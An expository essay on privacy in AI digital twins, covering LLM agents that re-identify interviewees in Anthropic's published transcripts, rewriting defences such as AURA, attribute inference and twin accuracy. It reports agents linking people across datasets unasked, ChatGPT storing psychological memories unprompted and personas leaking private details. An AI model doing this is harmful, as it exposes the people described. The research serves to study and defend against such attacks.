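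The five trait scores reveal far less than the separate answers. The eight extraversion answers add up to a total between 8 and 40, so there are only 33 possible scores. Multiplying the number of possible scores for all five traits gives about 61 million combinations. The US has more than four times as many adults, and most people score somewhere near the middle, so many adults must share a typical combination. Giving out scores instead of separate answers makes it much harder to recognise a person by their questionnaire, though in a study of two thousand people most sets of scores would still be unique.

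To identify someone from a unique pattern of answers, an attacker needs a second record that links the pattern to a name, perhaps from an employer's personality test or an online quiz. Such records exist because psychologists and companies reuse the same scales. Someone with a participant's named answers to even one of the 19 tests in the public Twin-2K-500 data could look for the closest match in the data and then read the other answers in that record, including those to the depression questions.

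The participant's answers on the two occasions would differ somewhat. If a person repeats each answer with a probability of 80%, an invented but plausible figure, all 44 answers will match only about once in 18,000 attempts (0.8⁴⁴). Few attackers would require an exact match, though. The same person would still repeat about 35 of their 44 answers, whereas a stranger who answered at random would match about nine. Real strangers would match more than nine because some answers are popular, but the right record would usually still be the closest.

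Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, tested this kind of imperfect matching on film ratings that Netflix had published without names. They used an AI agent, which is a language model that can use tools and work through a task in steps. They gave it the records of 1,000 users and two ratings from one of them. They had altered the ratings used as clues, moving about half by one star and shifting the dates by up to three weeks. An agent using GPT-5 picked the right user 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an older method designed for the purpose. With eight ratings, the agent was right 99.0% of the time. The comparison with questionnaires is loose, because a person's choice of films is itself a clue, whereas everyone who takes the Big Five Inventory rates the same statements. Still, the results suggest that changed answers offer little protection.

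Data holders have traditionally relied on k-anonymity, a rule that every combination of quasi-identifiers must occur at least *k* times. With *k* = 5, an attacker who finds the right group has at most a one-in-five chance of choosing the right record. Data holders meet the rule by merging exact ages into ranges, or towns into regions. This works for half a dozen details, but not if every answer counts as a quasi-identifier, because nearly all records would stay unique until the merging had destroyed most of the information a persona needs.

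### An attack by the data's own keepers

Lundberg and colleagues faced this problem before language models could search the web. In 2017 they ran the Fragile Families Challenge, in which hundreds of researchers tried to predict outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and eviction, for children in a long-running US study, many of them disadvantaged. These researchers received a file with 12,942 variables on each of 4,242 families, covering the home, school, health, and parents' criminal history.

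Before releasing the file, the organisers tried to re-identify the people in it. They looked for outside data that contained names and some of the same variables, and found a source in which many respondents had a unique combination of those variables, as they did in the study. The attack needed no geographic information. The organisers don't name the source because other researchers already had copies of the study data, but they give a similar, invented example. A mother registered with the Green Party in 2000, the Republicans in 2002 and the Democrats in 2004, and voted in each year's primary but never in the general election. She may be the only woman of her age in the country with that record.

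The exercise led them to remove or alter the variables an attacker was most likely to use, and to list possible attackers. They took seriously the "nosy neighbor", who knows one participant well and wants to learn more about that person. For example, a mother could use her own answers to find her family in the file, then read what the child's father had told the interviewers. Collections of life-story interviews face the same threat, since relatives and former partners already know most of the story.

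The organisers considered methods with mathematical guarantees of privacy but judged them unworkable for so many variables. They relied instead on keeping a low profile and screening applicants. About ten of the 472 applications raised concerns, and one applicant with experience of re-identification attacks never answered the follow-up email and so received no data. The organisers also advise against calling data "anonymized". They argue that it is more honest to say that someone has taken steps to make the data less identifiable, and that overconfident claims tempt privacy researchers to disprove them.

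These precautions were more effective because attacks were laborious. In 2017, an attacker needed technical skill and would have had to assemble national records from sources that differ from state to state. AI agents that search the web have since eliminated most of that work for attacks on interviews.

### Identifying people in the Anthropic interviews

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about using AI at work, conducted by its model, Claude. The participants were 1,000 people from a general range of occupations, 125 scientists and 125 people in creative professions. According to Anthropic (2025), each interview lasted 10 to 15 minutes and all participants consented to public release of the transcripts. The company redacted some identifying details before publishing them. The collection is the best available test of what happens when someone publishes AI-conducted interviews,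 although these are much shorter and much narrower in subject than a Stanford life story.

Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, had results within a day. As she reports in Li (2026), *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, she focused on the scientists, whom the interviewer had asked to describe a recent research project. In 24 of the 125 transcripts, the scientist discussed published work. Widely available language models with web search matched six of those transcripts to specific publications, and Li confirmed the matches by reading both. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

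Finding an interviewee's publication does not always identify the interviewee. Some of the six had discussed a thesis, which has a single author. A paper with five authors leaves five candidates, though anyone who knows the team could probably tell which of them was interviewed. In a seventh case, Li's method found earlier papers by much the same group, but she didn't count it because the project was apparently still under review. She expects some participants to become easier to identify as their work is published.

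In several of the successful cases, the interviewer's follow-up questions gradually drew out details that were harmless individually but distinctive together. This is a particular problem for persona building, because follow-up questions are what make an interview more informative than a form.

Being identified could have serious consequences even for someone interviewed about work. Some scientists admitted to doubts about their technical skills or criticised colleagues. Others described uses of AI that a journal or employer might forbid.

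Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, ran their own agent on the same transcripts a month later. The set contains 125 scientists, and the researchers tried to identify the 33 who had talked about their past research. The agent proposed names for 11, of which the researchers judged nine right and two wrong, and it refused or gave no name for the other 22. Later papers report the result as either nine of 125 or nine of 33, and both are correct. Ko and colleagues independently confirmed six scientists with another agent, but neither they nor Li disclose identities, so the papers don't show how far the two sets overlap.

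None of these researchers had a list of participants to check their answers against, so they judged whether a transcript matched a public profile too closely to be a coincidence. To measure their agent's accuracy, Lermen and colleagues also tested it on 338 users of the Hacker News forum who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. After the researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, the agent identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. The 67% is probably too high for people who want to stay hidden, since they are presumably harder to find than people who link to their own CV. The researchers argue that the low rate of wrong names is more likely to hold for this group.

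An agent may also identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small invented tables that had one person in common. Only one of the tables included names or customer numbers. They asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 linked the person across the tables in 70% to 80% of cases, depending on the kind of data, and GPT-5 did so in at most 25%. A general instruction to protect privacy reduced these rates to 7% for Claude and zero for GPT-5. A researcher who asks an agent to summarise a set of transcripts could therefore learn an interviewee's name by accident.

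### What the participants had agreed to

Li told Anthropic about her results and recommended withdrawing the data set, at least temporarily, and asking participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them not to share identifying information if they wanted to remain anonymous. It described the redaction as "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the data set's description but, as of early January 2026, had done nothing further. A spokesperson made the same point in Northeastern University's *Anthropic’s ‘anonymous’ interviews cracked by professor with an LLM* and added that the company follows rigorous de-identification procedures when research participants expect anonymity.

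This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Anthropic published the interviews without permission, but it is less convincing on anonymity. Li found that the interviewer had told people in the general workforce group that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Anthropic kept to this in the narrow sense that it attributed nothing to anyone, but a participant could easily have taken it to mean that nobody would be able to trace their answers back to them.

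The advice to leave out identifying details is also hard to follow. People know that their name and employer identify them, but they are less likely to realise that a description of their laboratory method does too. To properly answer the question about a recent project, a scientist has to describe the project, and the interviewer then asks for more detail.

Anthropic states that it may publish de-identified responses from interviews since late March 2026, in line with the choices participants make during the session. Letting people choose then is an improvement, especially if they can choose after seeing what they have said. But they still have to judge how identifiable their own words are, and even specialists disagree about that.

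### Interviews whose subjects are known

Wen and Li (2026), in *AGENTDOXX*, extended the attack to all 1,250 Anthropic interviews and reported 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. A match generally counted only if the transcript led to the same person in at least three of four separate runs, with high confidence in at least two. This rule removes lucky guesses, but not mistakes the model repeats in every run. The rate was higher among scientists than in the other groups, and only three of the 43 matches came from the creative professions.

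The 3.4% figure may be reassuring for most of the participants, but it only shows what particular models could do with short interviews about work. The attack's failure on the other participants also does not help the 43 people it identified.

To measure success properly, Wen and Li needed interviews with people whose identities they knew. They found 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum where users invite questions, and who had linked to pages about themselves. A language model used facts from those pages to write an invented interview for each person, and the researchers removed direct identifiers. Human judges could not tell these interviews from real Anthropic ones, guessing correctly 49.3% of the time.

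The researchers tested 15 combinations of model and settings. The five best named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. Three open-weight models did so in 15% to 28% without searching the web, relying on what they had learned in training, so cutting off an attacker's internet access would not protect everyone.

These results are weak evidence about the average interviewee. Everyone in the test had publicised themselves, and the facts in the interviews came from web pages, so there was always relevant information online. A stranger with a search engine would find it much harder to identify a warehouse worker with no public profile. Occupation made a large difference even within the test. Averaged over all the models and settings, attackers confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. A professor's institution, subject and publications together usually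 fit only one person, while many actors share the same film credits.

Perhaps the most worrying result is that attackers can tell fairly well which of their suggested names to believe, even without knowing any of the answers. For the six strongest search-enabled attackers, only 18% to 45% of all suggestions were correct, but 89% to 97% of those they marked as high-confidence were correct.

Naming the wrong person also does harm. When an agent's search results included the right person but the agent didn't choose them, it usually named another specific person. That person might then be held responsible for opinions or a breach of company policy that an interviewee described in confidence.

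It is hard to say how easily people could be identified from life-story interviews, because the Stanford transcripts are unpublished and outsiders can't run the same attack on them. The transcripts contain far more personal detail than the Anthropic interviews, including answers to a question about date of birth, but less of it resembles a published paper. Strangers might therefore find it harder to identify participants by searching, but relatives, colleagues and anyone with access to official records might recognise them more easily.

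### Hiding the person while keeping the interview

The usual defence is software that finds and masks names, places, organisations and dates. Wen and Li tested it on 143 of their transcripts, a mix of easy and difficult cases chosen from those that at least one attacker had already identified. Masking reduced the average success rate of 12 attackers from 75.1% to 62.0%, but 85.3% of the transcripts were still identified by at least one attacker. The software changed less than half a percent of the text, because people were mostly identifiable from ordinary wording, such as a description of their role combined with a project and a period of years.

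Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better. It reduced the attackers' average success rate to 34.2%, and no attacker identified the interviewee in 44 of the 143 transcripts. Some of the stronger models flagged the contradictions this created but attributed them to transcription errors and still gave the right name. However, a twin built from the altered transcript would answer as someone with a different job or home town.

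Telling the attacking model to respect privacy lowered the success rate further, to 21.6%, but an attacker has no reason to include that instruction. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results. Companies that run models for their customers can build in refusals, but they can't control an open-weight model on someone else's computer, and two of the five best attackers were open-weight.

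*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents AURA, a method that rewrites only the risky passages. A language model with web search first looks for details that could lead to the interviewee, including ones outside a standard list such as age and occupation. AURA masks the passages containing them and generates several sets of replacement wording. For instance, to invent an example, "I breed cold-water corals for a lab in Bergen" might become "I look after marine animals for a research group". Other models then estimate what an attacker could still infer from each version and how much useful content it has lost. AURA chooses the safest version and considers usefulness only to break ties.

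The team tested the rewriting method on 53 real interviews from the Anthropic collection that their own attack had identified. This is more than the 43 in AGENTDOXX because their checking rule also accepted cases where the evidence led to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors. They then used three models to try to identify the interviewees from the rewritten text. To measure how useful that text remained, they took 4,758 pairs, each matching a fact about an interviewee's background with a finding from the interview, and counted how many a reader could still recover.

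| Method | Interviewees identified, of 53 (range over three attackers) | Useful content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Standard masking of names, places and dates | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite by a model, detailed instructions | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite by a model, minimal instructions | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| Earlier method with repeated rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with details chosen for each interview | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
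| Differential privacy, strictest setting | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differential privacy, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a result can reveal about any one piece of the original data. In this test, software applied it by replacing words partly at random. The strictest setting protected everyone because it left nothing useful in the text. The loosest kept less useful content than AURA and still left more people exposed to each of the three attackers. Detailed instructions for a single rewrite, covering what to preserve as well as what to change, gave less protection than minimal ones, apparently because the model followed the instruction to preserve content too closely.

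AURA is the best compromise in the table, but it doesn't guarantee anonymity. When Li and colleagues tested it against three attackers, up to seven people remained identifiable. AURA removed a quarter of the content but kept over 96% of the findings about what people thought and did, so most of the loss fell on their background. A researcher who wants to know how people use AI can probably accept this. It may matter more to a persona builder, who gives the model a person's background so that it can infer answers the person never gave. Li and colleagues didn't build personas from the rewritten interviews, so their results don't show how much less accurate those personas would be. Removing unusual background details could also affect members of small groups most.

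A defence also has to work against future attackers. On the 143 unmasked transcripts in the AGENTDOXX sample, GPT-4.1 Mini, released in April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people with web search. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1% at its highest reasoning setting. The two models aren't direct equivalents, so the gap somewhat overstates the pace of progress, but a transcript that is safe to publish this year may not be safe next year. A project that keeps control of its transcripts can repeat the attack whenever a better model appears and rewrite any interviews in which the person is identified.

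## What a persona can reveal beyond what was said

An interview can be used to deduce facts that the person did not state, which is called attribute inference. Unlike re-identification, this can expose someone whose identity the attacker already knows. For example, an employer who knows which employee a persona represents could ask it about her health, her politics or her plans to leave.

*Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) defines the attack formally. The attacker has a text *t* that somebody wrote and a list of attributes to find out, such as age, gender and location. A prompt *P(t)* wraps the text in instructions, and the model *M* returns a guess *ŷ* for each attribute:

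ŷ = M(P(t))

An attribute inference attack guesses facts about a person from text, and it succeeds to the extent that the guesses are correct. A persona builder does much the same thing when using an interview transcript to predict the person's answer to the next question. A twin that correctly answers a question its source person never discussed has performed attribute inference, whatever its builder intended.

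### Answers in the transcript and answers between the lines

Park and colleagues describe two processes behind their twins' answers. In retrieval, the model finds the answer in the transcript, often in reply to a different question. A participant asked about health might say "My health is so bad that I can't even work", which also answers a survey question about employment. In inference, the model works out an answer the participant never gave. For example, someone who has been "on disability for about 17 years" presumably has no supervisor at work.

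Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read the full transcripts of 200 participants to measure how much the interviews revealed. For each of 150 survey questions, the model classified the participant's answer as stated in the transcript, inferable from it with reasonable confidence, or neither. It did the same for the Big Five statements and the economic games.

| Kind of question | Stated | Stated or implied |
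|---|---|---|
| All 150 survey questions | 10.5% | 41.4% |
| Facts and behaviour | 32% | 70% |
| Self-descriptions | 16% | 72% |
| Political attitudes and votes | 2% | 26% |
| Social and moral attitudes | 1% | 24% |
| Big Five statements | 2.6% | 53% |
| Choices in economic games | 0% | 5.5% |

Participants implied about three survey answers for every one they stated. The gap was even wider for personality. Participants almost never rated themselves on a Big Five statement, but the transcripts supported a rating on more than half of the statements, and on 84% of those about neuroticism, which covers worry, moodiness and depression.

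These percentages measure how often the model found a basis for a conclusion, not how often the conclusion was right. The same model also played the twins. Some inferences are close to certain. For example, a participant who said "I usually vote in every election" probably voted in 2016. Others are less certain, such as inferring an opinion on the death penalty from "I am very liberal or progressive".

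Both processes contribute to the twins' accuracy but don't fully explain it. In an earlier test on 59 twins, the team set aside the 30 survey questions that the transcripts most often answered outright. The interview twins still led twins with only a demographic prompt by 0.095 in relative accuracy. When the team also set aside the 30 questions that were easiest to infer, the lead fell to 0.080. In the newer analysis, the interview twins were 5 percentage points more accurate than the demographic ones even on questions that the labelling model marked as having no clear basis for an answer. A participant who deleted every revealing remark from the transcript might therefore still leave information that the model could use to predict their answers.

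Questionnaires aren't safer in this respect. When the team gave the model a person's other survey answers instead of the interview, those answers directly stated only 5.5% of the missing answers, but they stated or implied 54.8% of them.

### From a lift to work to a diagnosis

Innocent remarks can lead to a sensitive conclusion. In an invented example, a warehouse worker tells an interviewer that her sister drives her to work at the moment. People get lifts for many reasons, but one is a recent seizure, after which doctors or licensing rules often require people to stop driving for months. Suppose 5% of people who get lifts from relatives do so because of a recent seizure.

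Later she mentions that she no longer swims alone, and later still that she has swapped tasks with a colleague to stay off ladders. Suppose each of these is ten times as common among people who have had a seizure as among others who get lifts. Each remark then multiplies the odds by ten:

5 : 95 → 50 : 95 → 500 : 95

The probability of a seizure rises from 5% to 34% and then to 84%, although she has never mentioned an illness. A language model doesn't need to do this calculation explicitly. It has learned from its training text that the three precautions go together, so if a user asks her twin whether it has a long-term health condition, the twin may well answer yes.

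The calculation treats the remarks as independent evidence, so it may overstate the probability of seizures. Someone with vertigo might also avoid driving, swimming alone and climbing ladders. Either way, the remarks point to a medical condition that she chose not to mention.

### How conversation lets the transcript out

A prompt-based twin receives the interview transcript with every question, so it can repeat anything in the transcript. In open conversation, a user who asks what high school was like can get the story of the person's head injury.

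The builder can instruct the model to keep certain details private, but this competes with the instruction to answer as the person would. *Loose Lips* (2026) studied leaks of private information in conversations between AI agents. Instructions in the prompt could reduce leakage from the first round, but the longest conversations still gave the most opportunities for leaks. Changing the receiving model made almost no difference. The paper concludes that developers need to build safeguards into the system instead of relying on the prompt alone. For a twin, this could mean software that supplies only the passages needed to answer a permitted question.

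A model may leak one person's details while it speaks as somebody else. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?* (2026), a model played a character who had access to another character's biography. Rare words from that biography sometimes appeared in the model's lines, and a judge found the other character easier to identify when they did. Persona builders who put several people's material into one prompt run a similar risk.

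A user can assemble a profile even if each question is screened separately. For example, they might ask a twin how it has been sleeping, whether it still enjoys its hobbies and how its appetite is. Each question could pass as small talk, but together they resemble a depression questionnaire.

### Profiles from ordinary chatbot logs

Interviewees know that the interview is about them. Chatbot users rarely describe themselves, as *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) points out, but their requests for help with emails, translations and everyday tasks still reveal what they study, like to eat or believe. Privacy tools that detect names and addresses miss most of this. *Beyond PII* (2025) argues that such tools cover what people type but not what a model can infer from it, and that users are poorly placed to anticipate these inferences.

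A modest amount of text is enough to attempt a profile. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a tool, built for the study, that drew conclusions about people's health, personality, relationships and goals from their own ChatGPT histories, with their consent. It used at most 100 recent conversations per person and four messages from each conversation, and looked for themes that recurred across them.

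ChatGPT itself has also kept notes of this kind. InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a study of 80 users who had requested their data under European law. The researchers found 2,050 stored memories relating to 65 of them. ChatGPT had created 96% of these without being asked, and 52% contained psychological details. When one user asked for bands similar to Nirvana, ChatGPT recorded that this person loves Nirvana. The guess is reasonable, but the user might have been choosing a present. OpenAI introduced a new memory system in January 2026, so the figures describe an older version.

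The evidence that such profiles are accurate is mixed. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users and trained a model to predict their personality traits. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that the model was right up to 60% of the time. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) tested models without special training and found almost no relationship between their guesses and people's own ratings. The best correlation was 0.05 for "Is reserved" and 0.17 for "Tends to find fault with others", where 1 would be perfect agreement.

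A persona can seem convincing even if the profile behind it is wrong. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations*, built personas from 200 single conversations in two public collections of chatbot logs. The personas' behaviour in test situations matched their self-described personalities fairly closely. But nobody had measured the real users' personalities, so this consistency doesn't show that the personas resembled the users. The researchers acknowledge this, and note that the users had not provided their chats for psychological assessment.

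### Whether a wrong guess is about the person

Suppose the warehouse worker's twin suggests that she stopped driving because she lost her licence for drink-driving. This is false, and it could damage her reputation if her employer believed it. It is less clear whether it also harms her privacy.

A persona's wrong guess about someone can still harm her privacy, even though it reveals no fact about her. To clear her name, she might have to disclose the truth, for example by telling her employer about a seizure. Questioning a persona to find out whether she is ill also intrudes on her even if the answer is wrong, just as reading a stranger's diary is an intrusion even if the reader misunderstands it. Protecting only correct guesses would be awkward in practice too, since somebody would have to investigate her to find out which ones were correct.

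If guesses about a person count as personal information, the category might have no limit. The fact that most men over 60 hold some opinion is hardly personal information about every man over 60. This matters for twins because much of the content of a twin's answers may come from assumptions about a group. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) found that twins given people's full questionnaire answers responded more like twins given only demographic details than like the real people.

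Whether a guess is about a group or a person should depend on how someone uses it. "Many warehouse workers have back trouble" is a claim about a group. It becomes a claim about a particular worker when her simulated twin says "My back has been bad for years" and a listener takes that as a description of her. There is reason to doubt the guess because it comes from a group pattern, but it is still about her. Whether the law treats it as her personal data is a separate question.

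So a wrong guess can harm both reputation and privacy, while a correct guess harms only privacy if the snooper never repeats it. If nobody can connect the twin with her, a false answer is unlikely to harm her personally, but it may still mislead people about warehouse workers.

### Impersonation, persuasion and screening

Most misuse of a finished persona involves taking it out of the setting where the person disclosed the material. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of AI impersonators built from private messages, applies the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity. Under this principle, people share information according to the norms of a particular setting, and sharing it there isn't consent to its use in another. The warehouse worker's remark about her sister was appropriate in a research interview. An insurer that drew a conclusion from it would break the norms of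 that interview, even though the remark itself was harmless.

Impersonation may not require the original material. *When Agents Learn to Be You* (2026) examined "persona skills", reusable instructions that a model distils from someone's past conversations so that an agent can act like them. A sample skill did not contain the conversations, but it kept the person's expertise, habits, writing style and likely background, along with the model's confidence in each guess about the background.

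The Stanford interview asked participants for their date of birth and their address at age 16, details some organisations use to check a caller's identity. A twin with access to these details could help a fraudster answer security questions in the person's own manner. Park and colleagues warned in 2024 that someone could manipulate a twin to produce defamatory statements and then attribute them to the participant. *Who are you?* suggests protocols for verifying that a twin has permission to act for someone. Fraudsters will still look for recipients who don't check for permission, and the protocols would not help in those cases.

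If people respond better to messages that suit their personality, an advertiser might profit from guesses about personality that are only slightly better than chance, because a badly chosen advertisement costs little. Cögendez and colleagues name personalised messaging as a way to misuse inferred traits. According to *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT for some US users in February 2026, with personalisation on by default. Advertising gives a company that holds intimate conversations a commercial reason to learn from them, though the test doesn't show that these advertisements use personality profiles.

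Errors matter much more when employers or insurers screen people. Suppose an insurer uses twins to look for depression among 10,000 applicants, of whom 800 have it and 9,200 don't. If the twins classify 80% of each group correctly, they will flag 640 applicants with depression and 1,840 without it. Only about a quarter of the flagged applicants would have depression. The rest might pay more or be refused cover without knowing why. Greater accuracy would reduce these false flags, but it would also expose more of the applicants who have depression and had decided not to say so.

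### Who may question the twins

In 2024, Park and colleagues planned two levels of access to the Stanford twins, modelled partly on genome banks. Academics who signed a usage agreement could get combined answers to fixed questions, such as those in the General Social Survey, for the whole sample or a subgroup. To ask individual twins their own questions, they would have to explain their project's purpose and possible harms to participants, then wait for approval. The team would keep the transcripts on its own server, log the queries and forbid commercial use.

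The November 2026 revision describes different access rules. The code and combined results are open to everyone. Researchers can apply to use participants' de-identified survey answers, the twins' answers to the same questions and a table of demographic details, for academic purposes only. The interviews and simulations remain private. The revision no longer describes a service that lets outsiders ask individual twins new questions.

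*ExploraTwin, a Non-Profit Research Platform for Digital Twin Simulations* (Venkat, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more open tool for academics and market researchers. The platform's main collection is Twin-2K-500, so most users will be questioning twins of real people. They can run surveys, chat with up to ten twins or hold a ten-minute voice discussion with up to five. They can also read each twin's prompt, which in the fullest version contains every answer from the source person's 500-question record. A survey costs about one cent per twin, so the free monthly allowance of $10 covers roughly 900 twins.

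Each rule prevents some kinds of misuse and leaves others possible:

| Rule | What it prevents | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford 2024: combined answers only | Drawing out one person's story in conversation | Working out one twin's answer by comparing groups |
| Stanford 2024: review before questioning individual twins | Projects with an openly harmful purpose | Intrusive questions within an approved project |
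| Stanford 2024: log of queries | Repeated misuse that nobody notices | Harm before anyone reads the log |
| Stanford, then and now: no commercial use | Authorised sale of the twins to advertisers or insurers | Commercial decisions based on published results |
| Stanford now: interviews and simulations withheld | New questions to the original twins | New twins built from the survey answers |
| ExploraTwin: label saying whether a persona represents a real person | Mistaking a twin for an invented character | Asking that twin about anything |
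| ExploraTwin: private uploads deleted after use | Other users finding the material on the platform | Uploading someone's answers without permission |

Comparing the totals for two groups that differ by one person can reveal that person's simulated answer. If 271 of 500 twins answer "yes", and 270 of 499 do when one person's twin is left out, that twin answered "yes". A minimum group size wouldn't prevent this, because both groups are large. The server would have to refuse overlapping requests or add small random errors to the totals.

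The current Stanford rules protect participants' life stories by withholding the interview transcripts, but they do less to prevent researchers from inferring things participants never said. An approved researcher could still build a new twin by putting a participant's survey answers into a prompt. In the team's own tests, twins built from survey answers predicted missing survey answers about as accurately as twins built from interviews. The academic terms restrict what the researcher may do with such a twin.

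Venkat and colleagues describe no review of users or their questions. A review would have limited effect for Twin-2K-500, because anyone turned away could download the public data and question the digital twins elsewhere. It would matter more for private uploads, because a user could upload the questionnaire answers of a former partner or an employee, and the platform's formatting checks would not show whether that person had agreed.

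## How faithfully a persona represents the person behind it

An "accurate" persona may be one that matches answers the person has already given, predicts answers they haven't yet given, or captures their reasons. Matching past answers is easy, because a model can copy them from a completed questionnaire in its prompt. Predicting new answers is harder, and a persona can do it well without having the person's reasons right.

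Suppose two neighbours oppose a plan to build flats on their street. One worries about traffic and the other about losing her view. A persona of either neighbour that answers "oppose" is correct. If the developer then promises that the new residents won't have cars, the first neighbour may change her mind, while the second has no reason to. A persona that opposes the plan for the wrong reason would probably fail to predict how the neighbour it represents would respond to the promise.

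### What a trait score leaves out

The invented respondent whose extraversion score came to 3.6 was talkative, outgoing and somewhat shy. Someone quite different could get the same score. She rates "Is talkative" 2 and both "Is reserved" and "Tends to be quiet" 4, but gives 5 for energy, enthusiasm and assertiveness, 3 for being outgoing and 1 for shyness. After reversal, her answers also add up to 29. Of the 390,625 possible sets of answers to the eight statements, 18,320 give this score. A twin that receives only the score has no information to distinguish the respondent who would chat to strangers at a party from the one who would take charge of a meeting.

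Giving the model the separate answers solves part of this problem, but even the full set describes tendencies rather than rules for making decisions. If a manager takes credit for a colleague's work, whether the assertive respondent objects may depend on how badly she needs the job and what happened the last time she spoke up, which the inventory doesn't cover.

### Whether a score measures what its name suggests

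Psychologists call extraversion a construct because researchers can't observe it directly and must infer it from what people say and do. A scale has construct validity if its scores reflect the construct. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) divides construct validity into two parts. The first is the process that produces an answer. A person who rates "Is talkative" draws on memories of conversations, while a model draws on patterns in text. The second is how the score relates to other measures. If talkative people report more friends, for example, their digital twins should too.

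A system can predict behavior correctly and still attribute it to the wrong psychological construct. Bonagiri and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts missed appointments from a patient's unreliable transport but labels the cause as low motivation. A clinic that trusted the label would try to motivate a patient who needs help with transport.

Zhang and Ma had four models answer personality inventories as simulated "twins" of particular people. They examined which statements went together in the twins' answers and how strongly each statement was tied to its trait. More relevant personal information improved the predictions, but the structure of the twins' answers still differed from that of people's answers. On one inventory, no set of twins matched the human pattern. More than half of the statements differed significantly in how strongly they were tied to their trait, and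 the ties were often stronger in the twins. On a second inventory, fewer than half differed. A person and a twin can therefore have the same openness score even though the openness statements relate to one another differently in people and in twins. A researcher who treats the two scores as interchangeable may partly be studying the model.

Psychologists face the same difficulty when they compare cultures. A scale has measurement invariance if it works the same way in each culture. Its statements must group into the same traits and indicate them equally well, and people with the same level of a trait must tend to give the same answers. If quietness is good manners in one country and a sign of unease in another, two equally extraverted people might rate "Tends to be quiet" differently, and the scale would make the person from the first country look less extraverted. A twin built from that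 score would contain this error in addition to any the model introduced.

There is little evidence on whether personas work equally well across cultures. Park and colleagues collected all their data in English. Zhang and Ma compared free text in English and Chinese, but not the questionnaire scales. In English, adding detailed personal information brought the content of the personas' writing closer to what people wrote, regardless of the model used. In Chinese, the effect depended on the model, and with one model the content moved further from what people wrote. Zhang and Ma treat the Chinese result as exploratory because the sample was small.

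These problems are a reason to test more than the share of a persona's answers that match the person's. Wang and colleagues designed an interview specifically about personality, and also checked whether the simulated scores were reliable, whether the statements grouped as the theory predicts and whether the scores were related to behaviour.

### What "85% accurate" meant

The best-known result for digital twins is the Stanford team's 2024 figure of 85% for the General Social Survey. This is the relative accuracy, which takes people's own consistency into account. The twins gave the same answer as their source person 68.85% of the time, and participants repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time:

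0.6885 / 0.8125 ≈ 0.85

The twins got nearly a third of the answers wrong, so reading the figure as 85 correct answers out of 100 considerably overestimates their accuracy. Random guessing would match 27% of the answers, which gives a relative accuracy of 0.33, so the baseline for this ratio is well above zero.

The table below gives the results of the November 2026 revision. Its last column divides each average by the participants' own average.

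| What the model received | Answers that matched the person's | Relative to retest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common answer for everyone) | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Demographic prompt | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
| People's own retest | 79.5% | 1.00 |

The demographic prompt was barely better than giving everyone the most common answer. The interview and the survey answers each added nine percentage points. Combining them added about three more, apparently because each contained information the other lacked. Interviews were better for predicting background, work, religion and well-being, while survey answers were better for predicting attitudes. Using both closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic prompt and people's own consistency.

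Personality predictions also improved. The correlation between the twins' trait scores and the participants' rose from 0.73 with demographics to 0.83 with the interview and 0.86 with both sources, compared with 0.95 when participants retook the test. On the five-point scale, the average error fell from 0.65 with demographics to 0.47 with both sources, while participants' own answers differed by 0.30 between the two tests. Predicting the sample's average scores for everyone also gives an error of 0.65, so the demographic twins' correlation of 0.73 overstates their accuracy.

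These results support the claim that detailed self-reports help a model predict answers it hasn't seen. But the unseen answers were of a familiar kind. When the model used survey answers, it predicted one part of a survey largely from the rest. A harder test would include questions on subjects that neither the interview nor the survey was designed to cover.

### A broader test with weaker results

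In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues ran such a test at Columbia University. They invited the people behind Twin-2K-500 to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods, online privacy and the sharing of misinformation. The researchers registered the outcomes in advance and put the same questions to each person's twin, which ran on GPT-4.1 with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions in its prompt.

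Their accuracy measure gives partial credit for near misses:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the two answers ÷ length of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and their twin answers 6, the distance is 1 out of a possible 6, so the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.833. The study also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers for each outcome. This shows whether people who give higher answers tend to have twins that give higher answers.

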